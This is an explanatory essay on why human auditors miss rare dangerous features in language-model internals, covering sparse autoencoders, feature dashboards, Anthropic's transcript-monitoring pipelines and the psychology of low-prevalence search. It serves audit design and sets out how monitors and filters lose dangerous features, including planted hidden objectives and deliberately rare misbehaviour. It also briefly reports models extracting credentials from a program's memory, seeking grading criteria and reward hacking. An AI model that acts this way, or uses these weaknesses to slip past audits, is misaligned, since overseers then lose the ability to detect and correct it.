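# Why human reviewers miss rare dangerous features when auditing a model's internals, and how to design audits against it

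## What does a person look at when auditing a model's internals, and what counts as a miss?

Auditing a language model's internals means examining what the model computes on the way to its answers, rather than testing the answers. Developers and outside evaluators do this to look for signs of deception, hidden goals and other hazards that may not show in the model's ordinary output. Software does most of the sifting, but at some stage a person reads short summaries of the concepts the model represents and picks out the few that could matter for safety. Radiologists reading screening scans and officers checking X-rayed luggage also search for rare targets among many harmless items. Experiments on those jobs, and on laboratory versions of them, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on people who review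 model internals, so audit designers have to reason from these similar tasks and ask how far the comparison holds.

The need for this kind of review is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team shifted over the past year from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards monitoring and investigating current ones. One reason for the shift is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a person who reads only outputs and written reasoning may catch less.

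### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of activations. A feature is a direction that tends to be active when a particular concept is present.

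To recover these directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) gives a small example. The model it examines sorts news articles by topic and has 768 activations per token. The SAE has 6,144 features, but only 8 may be active on any one token, and it is trained to reconstruct all 768 activations from those 8 as closely as possible. Because so few features can be active at once, training favors features that capture patterns recurring across many texts, and these patterns often match something a person can name.

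Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a far larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and wrote the reconstruction as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations for one token, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The first half of the SAE computes each fᵢ(x) as a weighted sum of the activations and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty that grows with total feature activity. This penalty limits how many features are active, in place of a fixed cap of 8. On an average token, fewer than 300 were active, out of dictionaries of a million features or more.

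The output is a numbered list of unnamed directions. A person or a program still has to work out what each one, such as feature 3,450, represents.

### Reading one dashboard

People auditing a model's internals look at a page called a feature dashboard, and several current versions are based on the one Bricken and colleagues built. Their feature 3,450 is a good example because they could check it against a known answer.

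A reviewer starts with the top-activating examples, which are the snippets of text where the feature was most active, with colour showing its strength on each token. For feature 3,450, these snippets are in Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens with activations above 5, so a reviewer who looked only at the top examples would label the feature "Arabic script".

Examples from lower in the activation range are messier. Where the feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 81% across its whole active range. Arabic script makes up just 0.13% of tokens in the text overall, so it is right to read this as an Arabic feature, but the feature is less clean than the top examples suggest. Weak examples can matter more to an auditor for other features. Among the features for bias and hatred in Claude 3 Sonnet, the strongest activations tend to come from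 blunt abuse, while some of the weaker ones correspond to subtler discrimination.

The promoted outputs are the tokens that become more likely when the feature is active, usually printed beside those that become less likely. Reviewers use them to see the feature's effects, and use the examples to see what triggers it. Feature 3,450 promotes Arabic characters and fragments of characters, and when the researchers switched it off, the model predicted Arabic text less well. Their model had only one layer, so the feature's effect on the output was easy to calculate. In a deep model, later layers further process what the feature contributes, so the list is a rougher guide to its effects.

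The last item is the machine-written label, which reviewers probably notice first. Neuronpedia, a public site where visitors can search more than 50 million features and similar objects, uses several labelling methods. In one, a language model writes a short description of a feature from the token where it activates most strongly, the 24 tokens around that point, and the ten outputs the feature promotes most. The results vary, and one recent label consists of the labelling model's working notes.

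The other panels can fail too. Neuronpedia's dashboard for one feature of a Google Gemma model lists promoted tokens such as "Resolved" and "tidy" but shows no activations, because the feature was never noticeably active on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each. The page gives a reviewer no evidence for calling the feature harmless.

A high automatic score for a feature's label doesn't guarantee that the label is reliable either. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether features respond to new passages that a language model writes to fit them. Eight features with interpretability scores above 0.9 did not respond to the new text at all, though for three of them the test itself may be at fault, because the passages opened abruptly with the words meant to activate the feature. Some features with scores of 0.6 or less mostly made sense to a human reader. When Kerrigan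 and colleagues watched five doctoral students use their dashboard, a common request was to see the whole article, because the snippet sometimes held too little context to show what the feature responded to. Pasting a snippet back into the tool could also produce different activations, because the missing text had been influencing them. The sample was small, but all five students already worked on interpretability, and a hurried reviewer is unlikely to need less context than they did.

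### What the auditor has to decide

An auditor needs to know where a feature comes from as well as what it is about. Suppose a new model slips a planted talking point into its answers. According to *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), an auditor would want to know whether the cause is generic to language models, shared across a family of related models, or specific to this model and possibly the trace of a hidden objective. Each diagnosis calls for a different repair. The hidden objectives planted in that work included promoting a made-up dessert brand and advocating Ptolemaic epicycles, the circles upon circles of ancient astronomy. A dashboard full of epicycles would contain no alarming words. In most models the feature would just represent a piece of the history of science, but in the model with the planted objective it could be what the auditor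 was looking for.

A dangerous feature is best defined as one whose activity would give an auditor reason to investigate a safety problem. The feature's existence is much weaker evidence of a problem. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying, power-seeking and backdoors in code, but warned against reading too much into them, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model that has learned from novels and court reports needs some representation of deceit to make sense of them. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "treacherous turns", an AI safety term for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. The texts that activate it most include a complaint about companies that introduce advertisements once they dominate a market, and another about prosecutors who need not keep their word after a confession.

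Activity at a suspicious moment is better evidence, though it still needs interpreting. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic used SAE features to screen training transcripts, discarding groups in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction. In a separate investigation, Anthropic's researchers examined a coding session from internal use in which the model had tried to extract credentials it lacked from a running program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during much of the search. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model tended to stop and refuse. Turning it down also reduced the searching, but the model then went about the task by ordinary means instead of refusing. In some other settings, a moderate boost made the bad action more common, while a stronger one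 suppressed it. The label was accurate, but a reader could not have told from it how changing the feature would affect the model's behavior.

A reviewer who flags a dashboard is asking for more work on it and doesn't need to be sure that anything is wrong. Passing a dashboard is closer to final, because nobody then has a reason to go back to it.

Besides dashboards, auditors also read written descriptions of a model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system that turns activations directly into sentences, and used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic cautions that such descriptions may include invented details. The reviewer's task is nearly the same as with a dashboard, since they still read a short machine-generated account, most likely of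 something harmless, and decide whether to flag it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Imagine 1,000 dashboards of which 10 are targets, meaning dangerous features in the sense just given. The prevalence, the share of items that are targets, is 1%. That figure is only for illustration, since nobody knows the true one for any deployed model. A reviewer goes through the pile, with this result:

| | Target (10) | Harmless (990) |
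|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 hits | 157 false alarms |
| **Passed** | 2 misses | 833 correct passes |

The hit rate is the share of targets that the reviewer flags, here 8 out of 10, and the miss rate is the remaining 2 out of 10. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags, here 157 out of 990, or about 16%. Only about one flag in twenty leads to a real target, so following up on flags will feel unrewarding.

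Overall accuracy is a bad way to judge this work. The reviewer made 841 of 1,000 decisions correctly, or 84%. A colleague who flagged nothing would score 99%, because 990 of the dashboards are harmless, but would miss every target.

Miss rates alone also don't show why a reviewer misses dangerous features. The reviewer may be unable to tell them from harmless ones, or may be able to but want overwhelming evidence before flagging. Psychologists separate these two cases with signal detection theory, which places every dashboard on a line according to how suspicious it looks to the reviewer. The harmless features form a bell curve, and the dangerous ones form a second bell curve of the same width further to the right. The curves overlap because some harmless features look suspicious and some dangerous ones don't. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's discriminability,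 d′. The reviewer flags everything to the right of a cut-off, and the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks is the criterion, c. A positive c means that the reviewer demands more evidence.

The misses are the part of the target bell to the left of the cut-off:

miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. By the same reasoning, the false-alarm rate is Φ(−c − d′/2). With d′ = 2 and c = 0, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both Φ(−1), or about 16%. Rounding to whole dashboards gives the counts in the table.

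Suppose the same reviewer becomes more cautious about flagging, moving the criterion to c = 1, but can still tell the features apart equally well. False alarms fall to about 2%, or 23 dashboards. The miss rate rises to Φ(0), which is 50%, so the reviewer misses five of the ten targets. Yet accuracy rises from 84% to 97%, so a team that tracked accuracy or the number of wasted follow-ups would think the reviewer had improved. Prevalence does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the miss rate through c, because people tend to demand more evidence when targets are rare.

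We can also calculate d′ and c from the hit and false-alarm rates. If z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. These formulas assume, for convenience, two bell curves of equal width, but dangerous features may well vary more than harmless ones, from weapons recipes to epicycles. A larger practical problem is that calculating a hit rate requires knowing which dashboards were targets, and in a real audit nobody does. A radiologist's miss may be discovered when the patient falls ill, but a feature passed by mistake can stay unnoticed indefinitely unless the audit team has planted known targets in the queue or the model later does something that prompts investigators to look again.

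Baggage and X-ray screeners search an image in which the target is either visible or not, whereas someone reading a dashboard judges text on a page that already shows a machine-generated assessment. Do dashboard readers still miss rare targets the way image screeners do?

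## How does a dangerous feature reach a reviewer, and where can it be lost first?

Some dangerous features never reach the auditor's screen. Auditors see only the features that software selects from a dictionary, which is itself incomplete. They can therefore miss a feature they were never shown, whereas a radiologist who misses a visible cancer had it in view.

Five things have to go right for an audit to catch a dangerous feature. The SAE's dictionary has to contain the feature. The pre-filter, the software that selects which features a person reviews, has to let it through. The feature's dashboard has to show the use that makes it dangerous, not just its harmless ones. The reviewer has to notice that use. Finally, the reviewer has to report it, which is a separate step because people sometimes notice something odd and don't report it, for instance after a week of flags that turned up nothing.

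Here is an invented example that starts with 1,000 dangerous features:

| Stage | Chance of passing | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary contains it | 0.8 | 800 |
| It survives the pre-filter | 0.9 | 720 |
| The dashboard shows the dangerous use | 0.8 | 576 |
| The reader notices | 0.7 | 403 |
| The reader reports it | 0.9 | 363 |

The audit finds 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 36%, of the dangerous features. The reader's detection rate, 0.7, is roughly the share of cancers that mammogram readers caught in one experiment when cancers were rare. They caught about 0.88 when cancers were common, and using that rate raises the result only to 46%. A reader who noticed everything would still find only 52%, because 424 of the 1,000 features never appeared in a recognizable form. A complete dictionary with the original reader would give 45%, nearly the same gain as raising the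 reader's rate to 0.88.

Nobody has measured these chances for a real audit, so we can't tell from the example which stage loses the most features. They are also hard to measure because each chance applies only to features that passed the earlier stages. A filter and a reader will probably both do well on a feature for nerve agents and both do badly on one for Ptolemaic epicycles. A team that tests every stage with obvious examples and multiplies the results will overestimate its audit's chance of catching a dangerous feature.

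### Too many features to read

An audit needs the pre-filter because people can't read every dashboard. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features, and it covers only one layer of the model. Reading every feature's dashboard at one minute each would take about 570,000 hours, or about 315 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year.

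That estimate is somewhat high, because 65% of those features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Skipping the dead ones cuts the job to about 110 years. But this is already a kind of filtering, and it could exclude a dangerous feature. A feature that responds only to a rare trigger, such as a password that switches on hidden behavior, could easily stay inactive for 10 million tokens.

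### What the dictionary leaves out

Even dictionaries of this size have gaps. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. They call their set of features incomplete, and they found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get their own features. A planted objective or an unusual weapon is likely to be rare in the text used to train the SAE, so the dictionary may lack a feature for it.

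*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* tried to check whether the same safety features turn up each time. It took 22 safety-relevant features that the researchers had listed for the 1-million dictionary and looked for counterparts in their list for the 34-million one. Seven had a counterpart, including the feature for biological weapons. The other 15 did not, including features for phishing, betrayal, secretly spying on someone and the steps in building a nuclear weapon. It concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features, and that whether a particular feature appears may depend on the random starting point of training.

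The count is limited because it compares two published lists, not the dictionaries themselves. A commenter noted that the lists were probably not exhaustive and gave 80% odds that a search of the full 34-million-feature dictionary would find at least some of the missing features. That seems right, so 7 out of 22 is a minimum for the overlap and a poor estimate of the chance that a dictionary contains a given feature. Still, an audit also ends in a list that somebody compiled. If the phishing feature was in the larger dictionary but nobody listed it, a person relying on the list would still miss it.

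Another commenter, who had once trained an SAE on chess data and got only chess features, suggested training the SAE on texts that contain the concepts one cares about. This should help more with dangers the auditors have thought of than with those they haven't.

### How Anthropic selects what people read

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a working pre-filter. The pipeline monitored the model during post-training, the phase that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into an assistant. At the end of the pipeline, people read transcripts of the model's work rather than dashboards, so features served mainly to select the transcripts.

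The researchers began with a list of concepts to watch for, including deception, unsafe behavior, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended). Software assembled contrastive pairs, which are examples that differ in whether a concept is present, and used them to find the matching SAE features. The researchers then added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

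The pipeline periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each watched feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if that peak was in the 99th percentile of a separate calibration set. Claude clustered the flagged transcripts and removed the clusters where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason. It then filtered the rest for notable or concerning behavior, and people read the most concerning transcripts.

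One transcript passed all these steps because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. In another transcript, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active as the model considered emptying them.

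The pipeline does find features, but it can lose them at every step, most obviously at the list of concepts. That list would not include epicycles, or most other concepts whose features are dangerous only in one particular model. The guilt feature also shows how hard it is to predict which concept will accompany which misbehavior.

The 99th-percentile cut-off has two drawbacks. First, each feature will flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts by construction. If 50 watched features behaved independently, 39% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one of them, so a language model has to filter the flags before anyone reads them. Real features overlap, so the true share would be lower. Second, the cut-off is relative to the calibration transcripts. If more than 1% of those already contained the bad behavior, some cases of it would fall below the cut-off.

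Sampling can miss very rare behavior, and a model might deliberately misbehave so rarely that the behavior appears in wide use but not in a small test. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could act at a chosen rate by asking it to do something harmless, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. Without a source of randomness, it never did so in 4,000 attempts. When the researchers suggested a way to choose randomly, it did so 18 times, about half the requested rate.

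Anthropic's description of the pipeline doesn't include figures for how many transcripts each step removed, or how many of those were worth reviewing. So outsiders can't estimate the pipeline's hit rate, and insiders may not be able to either.

Anthropic has since changed the procedure at least twice. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to its *System Card* (June 2026), the flagging was done with probes, which are small classifiers each trained to detect one concept directly from the activations. Probes don't depend on what an SAE learned, but somebody still has to think of each concept. They ran on every transcript for most of post-training, so sampling was much less of a problem. Claude again did the clustering and filtering, an AI investigator examined the internals behind the concerning transcripts, and people read the worst cases. A probe for boredom unexpectedly revealed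 one case of reward hacking.

By September, the selection started from behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator that examined the model's internals on transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already marked as concerning. Claude grouped the investigator's findings, and people reviewed the groups. This is an efficient way to explain bad behavior that someone has already spotted, but a poor way to discover a hidden objective that has not yet affected what the model does, because monitoring would have no behavior to flag.

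### Features that don't respond

A feature can be in the dictionary and on the watch list and still fail to activate when it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* measured this for a Google Gemma model by testing each feature on ten new texts that a language model had written to match it. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

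People compared the new texts with the originals, without knowing which were which, to check whether the new ones were poor imitations. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features rather than the quality of the texts.

Around 6% of clearly interpretable features fail to activate on at least half of the text they appear to be about. The figure for dangerous features could well be higher, because *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* covers only features that were active often enough to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens and that still activated when the researchers shortened those examples. In a dictionary of a million features, these two requirements excluded 79% of features. Average sensitivity also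 fell as dictionaries grew. A bigger dictionary is more likely to contain the feature an auditor needs, but that feature may activate less reliably on the text it should flag.

One known cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described. SAE training rewards having few features active at once, so a general feature for mathematics may stay off when a narrower one for algebra is on. A general feature for deception could likewise stay off when a narrower one for faking test results is on. If the watch list includes only the general feature, the transcript won't be flagged.

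*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found silent features even in a toy model whose true features were known. A well-trained SAE closely recovered the directions of 22 true features, the usual test of success, but two of the 22 matching SAE features never fired when they should have. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model, one feature in seven failed the same way. These are tiny samples from a single researcher, but they are consistent with the Gemma results.

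### Filters that overlook rare items

The language model that does the clustering and filtering can also miss things, and some evidence suggests it misses a larger share of them when they are rare. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three open models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. Between 5% and 50% of the text was toxic, offensive or hateful. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when these made up less of the list. The models also found fewer when the researchers added harmless sentences without changing the number of harmful ones.

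The models flagged about the right number of sentences, but not the right ones. They were also worse at spotting implied harm than explicit harm, which matters for audits because a deceptive model is unlikely to state outright what it is hiding.

Judging sentences one at a time helped Llama 3 catch 98% of the toxic comments in one collection, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. That may be a good trade-off for a pre-filter if there is enough money for the extra calls and enough capacity to handle the false alarms.

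This result may not carry over to a real audit. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than the Claude models that filter transcripts at Anthropic. The lists were made of random sentences, and even the lowest proportion of harmful text, 5%, is much higher than an audit is likely to see. It is unknown how much harmful text a current model would miss at a proportion of one in 10,000, but an audit team could find out with fairly little effort by planting known cases in the filter's input.

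### Dashboards that hide the dangerous use

Even if the feature reaches a reviewer, its label is based on its strongest activations and may not fit the rest. For example, the best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labelled as representing the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own automatic ratings, the text around a median activation of this feature is irrelevant to the bridge, and estimates from a graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the activations.

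A commenter replied that weak activations have less effect on the model's output, so weighting each activation by its strength would be fairer. Weighting is a reasonable way to decide what a feature mostly does, but it would play down weak activations, such as those for subtler discrimination in the bias features.

### What a filter does to prevalence

A pre-filter also changes how rare dangerous features are among those that people review. If a dictionary has 1,000,000 features, 20 of them dangerous, a filter that passes 95% of the dangerous features and 1% of the harmless ones lets through 19 dangerous features and about 10,000 harmless ones. The review queue then has 10,019 dashboards, and the prevalence of dangerous features in it is 0.19%.

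That is 95 times the prevalence in the full dictionary, but targets are still very rare. At one minute per dashboard, a reader would need about 21 eight-hour days to get through the queue and would find one target in every 527 dashboards, or less than one a day.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds, meaning the number of dangerous features divided by the number of harmless ones:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

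For this filter the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. Lowering the false-alarm rate can raise the multiplier far more than improving the hit rate can. A perfect hit rate would raise the prevalence only from 0.19% to 0.20%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 1.9%.

A second filter of the same quality, if its errors are independent of the first's, multiplies the odds that a remaining feature is dangerous by 95 again. This leaves about 18 dangerous and 100 harmless features, a prevalence of 15%, and reading them takes two hours. The second filter also loses roughly one more dangerous feature.

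Independence is a big assumption, though, because two filters that use the same machine-written labels will tend to make mistakes on the same features. If the second filter passed half of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, the queue would still hold about 5,000 dashboards, and only 0.36% of them would show dangerous features. A filter that uses labels followed by one that checks each feature's effect on behavior should do better than two that use labels.

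Filtering probably also makes the remaining judgments harder. The harmless features left in the queue are those the filter flagged as dangerous, and many will look dangerous to a person too. A reviewer's d′ is therefore likely to be lower on this queue than on a random set of dashboards, even though the higher prevalence of dangerous features should help.

### Would AI reviewers make the human problem moot?

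If language models can cluster, filter and investigate, they could presumably read the final queue too, and then people's ability to find rare targets would hardly matter. This argument has some merit because models can read far more than people can, they are improving quickly, and a good second filter raises the share of dangerous features in the queue more than any reviewer training could.

An AI reviewer is another stage in the chain and has its own miss rate. It may also miss the same features as the filters before it, particularly if they are all versions of the same model. Anthropic tests for one form of this problem by having Claude grade transcripts of unacceptable behavior, sometimes telling it that Claude produced them and sometimes that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the transcripts were Claude's, by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. A bias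 that small would change few verdicts. The greater worry is blind spots that the reviewer shares with the model under review, which this test can't detect.

People also still do the last reading in each of the three Anthropic procedures described above. Even if they stopped, somebody would have to check that the AI reviewers were working, most naturally by looking through what they rejected. In the example, the first filter rejects about 990,000 features, one of which is dangerous. A person who checked 10,000 of these at random would find nothing 99% of the time. If the filter were far worse and lost half of the dangerous features, the same check would still find nothing about 90% of the time, even if the reader never missed a target. A real reader would be searching at a prevalence of one in 100,000 or less.

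## Why do people miss targets that are rare?

Depending on the filters, a reviewer may read a queue in which 15% of the dashboards show dangerous features, or a set of rejected dashboards in which one in 100,000 does. Psychologists have found, in experiments with pictures instead of dashboards, that miss rates rise steeply as targets become rarer, but they still disagree about the cause.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the founding experiment in 2005 as *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. They asked volunteers to look for a tool in pictures of cluttered, overlapping objects, somewhat like X-rayed luggage. The volunteers pressed one key for "tool" and another for "no tool", and learned at once whether they were right. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. False alarms became less common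 as tools became rarer, as Wolfe noted in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016).

The miss rate rose by 9 percentage points when prevalence fell from 50% to 10%, and by another 14 when it fell from 10% to 1%. On a logarithmic scale, the slope is nearly constant, at 13 or 14 points for every tenfold drop in prevalence. If it stayed constant, people would miss about 40% of targets at 0.19%, the prevalence in the earlier example of a queue that had passed one filter. Two steps are weak evidence for extrapolation, but a far larger data set also shows a logarithmic pattern.

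That data set comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analyzed it in a 2013 paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. The data covered about 200 million trials and 78 kinds of contraband, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science. Players found only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of items from kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time. A logarithmic function of frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection rates between kinds.

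The game is weaker evidence that rarity itself causes misses than the 2005 experiment, in which the same sort of tool was common in one block and rare in another. In Airport Scanner the rare items were different objects from the common ones. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see, and players had fewer chances to learn what they looked like. But the game resembles an audit in that its frequencies are for individual kinds of target. Dangerous features as a class might make up 1% of a queue, but a reviewer might see a feature for a planted interest in epicycles only once in a career.

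### A stricter criterion

People may demand more evidence before reporting a target when they expect few targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one near 50%. The criterion for reporting a target, c, was higher at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. Discriminability, d′, did not change consistently. The average may be somewhat inflated because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. They still expect a shift in the same direction in nearly all future experiments.

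However, c only summarizes a pattern of hits and false alarms, and a person can produce that pattern in several ways. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the tool search in 2007 with 3 to 18 separate objects on a plain background. Ten of their twenty volunteers did the ordinary version of the task. The table gives their average error rates, with d′ and c calculated from those averages:

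| Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The ability to tell tools from other objects stays the same while the criterion more than doubles. Fleck and Mitroff argued that people had not become more demanding, although the results closely fit that explanation. The fit is this neat partly by luck, because each false-alarm rate reflects only about four to seven errors.

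### Pressing the key too soon

The other ten volunteers had an extra key that reversed their previous answer. Before any corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools at the three prevalences, much like the first group. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. At the lowest prevalence, people corrected more than half of their misses without any hint that they had made a mistake. Misses accounted for about 94% of all corrections.

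Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses of rare targets are slips. After dozens of "no tool" answers in a row, a person presses the usual key and realizes a moment later that there was a hammer. The response times are consistent with this. In the group without the extra key, people responded 231 milliseconds faster on the trials leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. After a miss, they slowed down by 161 milliseconds, although nobody had told them they had missed anything.

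This explains some of the effect, but probably not all of it. A rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but a test on ten people can easily fail to detect a real difference of that size. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, which used a simulated baggage search. Slowing people down has also helped less than we would expect if haste were the problem. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers got "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly, but their miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that the volunteers may have delayed starting their search, or that watching the clock distracted them.

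How likely reviewers are to make slips on dashboards depends largely on their pace. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds per display on average, and the researchers doubted that slips explain many misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Slips would probably explain few misses for a reviewer who spends a full minute on every dashboard, too. But reviewers may pass most dashboards in a few seconds, because a feature for French articles or closing brackets needs no more time, and slips are likely during those quick runs.

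### Stopping the search too soon

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner explained the fast responses differently. They proposed that people who keep finding nothing lower their quitting threshold, meaning that they search each picture for less time and sometimes give up before reaching the target. A later model by Wolfe and Van Wert combines this with the stricter criterion, so that prevalence changes both how long people search and how much evidence they need about each object they inspect.

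Eye tracking supports the idea. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an experiment at 10% prevalence in which people had never looked at the target in 76% of misses. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* shows where the threshold may come from. The researchers tracked people's eyes and secretly inserted the target partway through a search to control how long people took to find it. When targets turned up early, people spent about 25% less time on displays without a target than people in a control experiment. People also looked at fewer objects when targets turned up after two seconds than after four.

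People therefore seem to learn how long to search from how long their successful searches take. In an audit, if most of the dangerous features a reviewer finds are obvious, with "nerve agent" in the label, the reviewer may learn that a few seconds per feature are enough. Subtle ones, whose danger shows only in the weaker examples at the bottom of the page, would take longer to spot, but the reviewer rarely finds one and so has little reason to slow down.

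Becker and colleagues tested whether people still miss rare targets more often when they can't stop searching early. Their volunteers watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw a target, which was a T for some people and an L for others. New shapes kept arriving, and there was no key for "absent", so nobody could end a search early. Others searched still pictures that stayed up for six seconds whatever they pressed. If quitting caused most of the extra misses, the effect of rarity should have been much smaller with moving shapes, but it was about the same size in both versions. In a second experiment, each person looked for both letters, one at 10% prevalence and the other at 40%. Someone who stops early should miss both letters equally often, but people missed the rare one more.

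The statistics are also evidence against quitting as the main cause. If a reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 starts passing 30% of dashboards without reading them, the hit rate falls from 84% to 59% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 11%. These new rates give a higher c of 0.5 but a lower d′ of about 1.4. Caruso and colleagues found no such fall in d′ on average.

Becker and colleagues favor an "activation threshold" as the explanation for the 76% of missed targets that nobody looked at. This threshold is roughly how much an object in peripheral vision must resemble the target before a person looks directly at it. If expecting few targets raises the threshold, people will apply a stricter standard before they look as well as after, and would leave targets uninspected even with plenty of time. Someone skimming a dashboard may do much the same with text, stopping only at words that seem alarming.

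### Looking without recognizing

People also miss rare targets that they look at directly. Radiology researchers have long used eye tracking to sort misses into three categories, which Wolfe describes. In a search error, the reader never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the reader looks at it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the reader examines it at length but doesn't report it. The traditional estimate is that the three are about equally common.

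*Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) tried to separate misses caused by failures of perception from those caused by stopping the search early or by slips of the hand. It used both ordinary search with eye tracking and streams of pictures shown one after another at a pace viewers could not control. In the streams, viewers had no search to cut short, but they still missed targets more often when the targets were rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work and related eye-tracking research, and reports that people who look straight at a target take longer to identify it and are more likely to dismiss it when it is rare.

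A stricter criterion could explain some of these dismissals, because a person who wants overwhelming evidence will reject a real but unclear target. Dewis and colleagues propose that inattention explains many of them. They had 60 people each do 1,420 searches for a colored T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of searches. After one in four searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when they said their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. Once the analysis included mind wandering, prevalence did little to help predict who would miss a target.

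The title overstates this result. The researchers did not control when people's minds wandered, so they could not show that wandering caused the misses. On searches without a target, there was no clear difference in wandering between the two groups, though one would be expected if long stretches without targets bore people. In the best-fitting statistical model, prevalence had no influence on misses, either directly or through wandering. Taken literally, that would mean there was no low-prevalence effect, but the same volunteers showed one. Dewis and colleagues favor a milder view, in which prevalence acts partly through wandering and partly in other ways.

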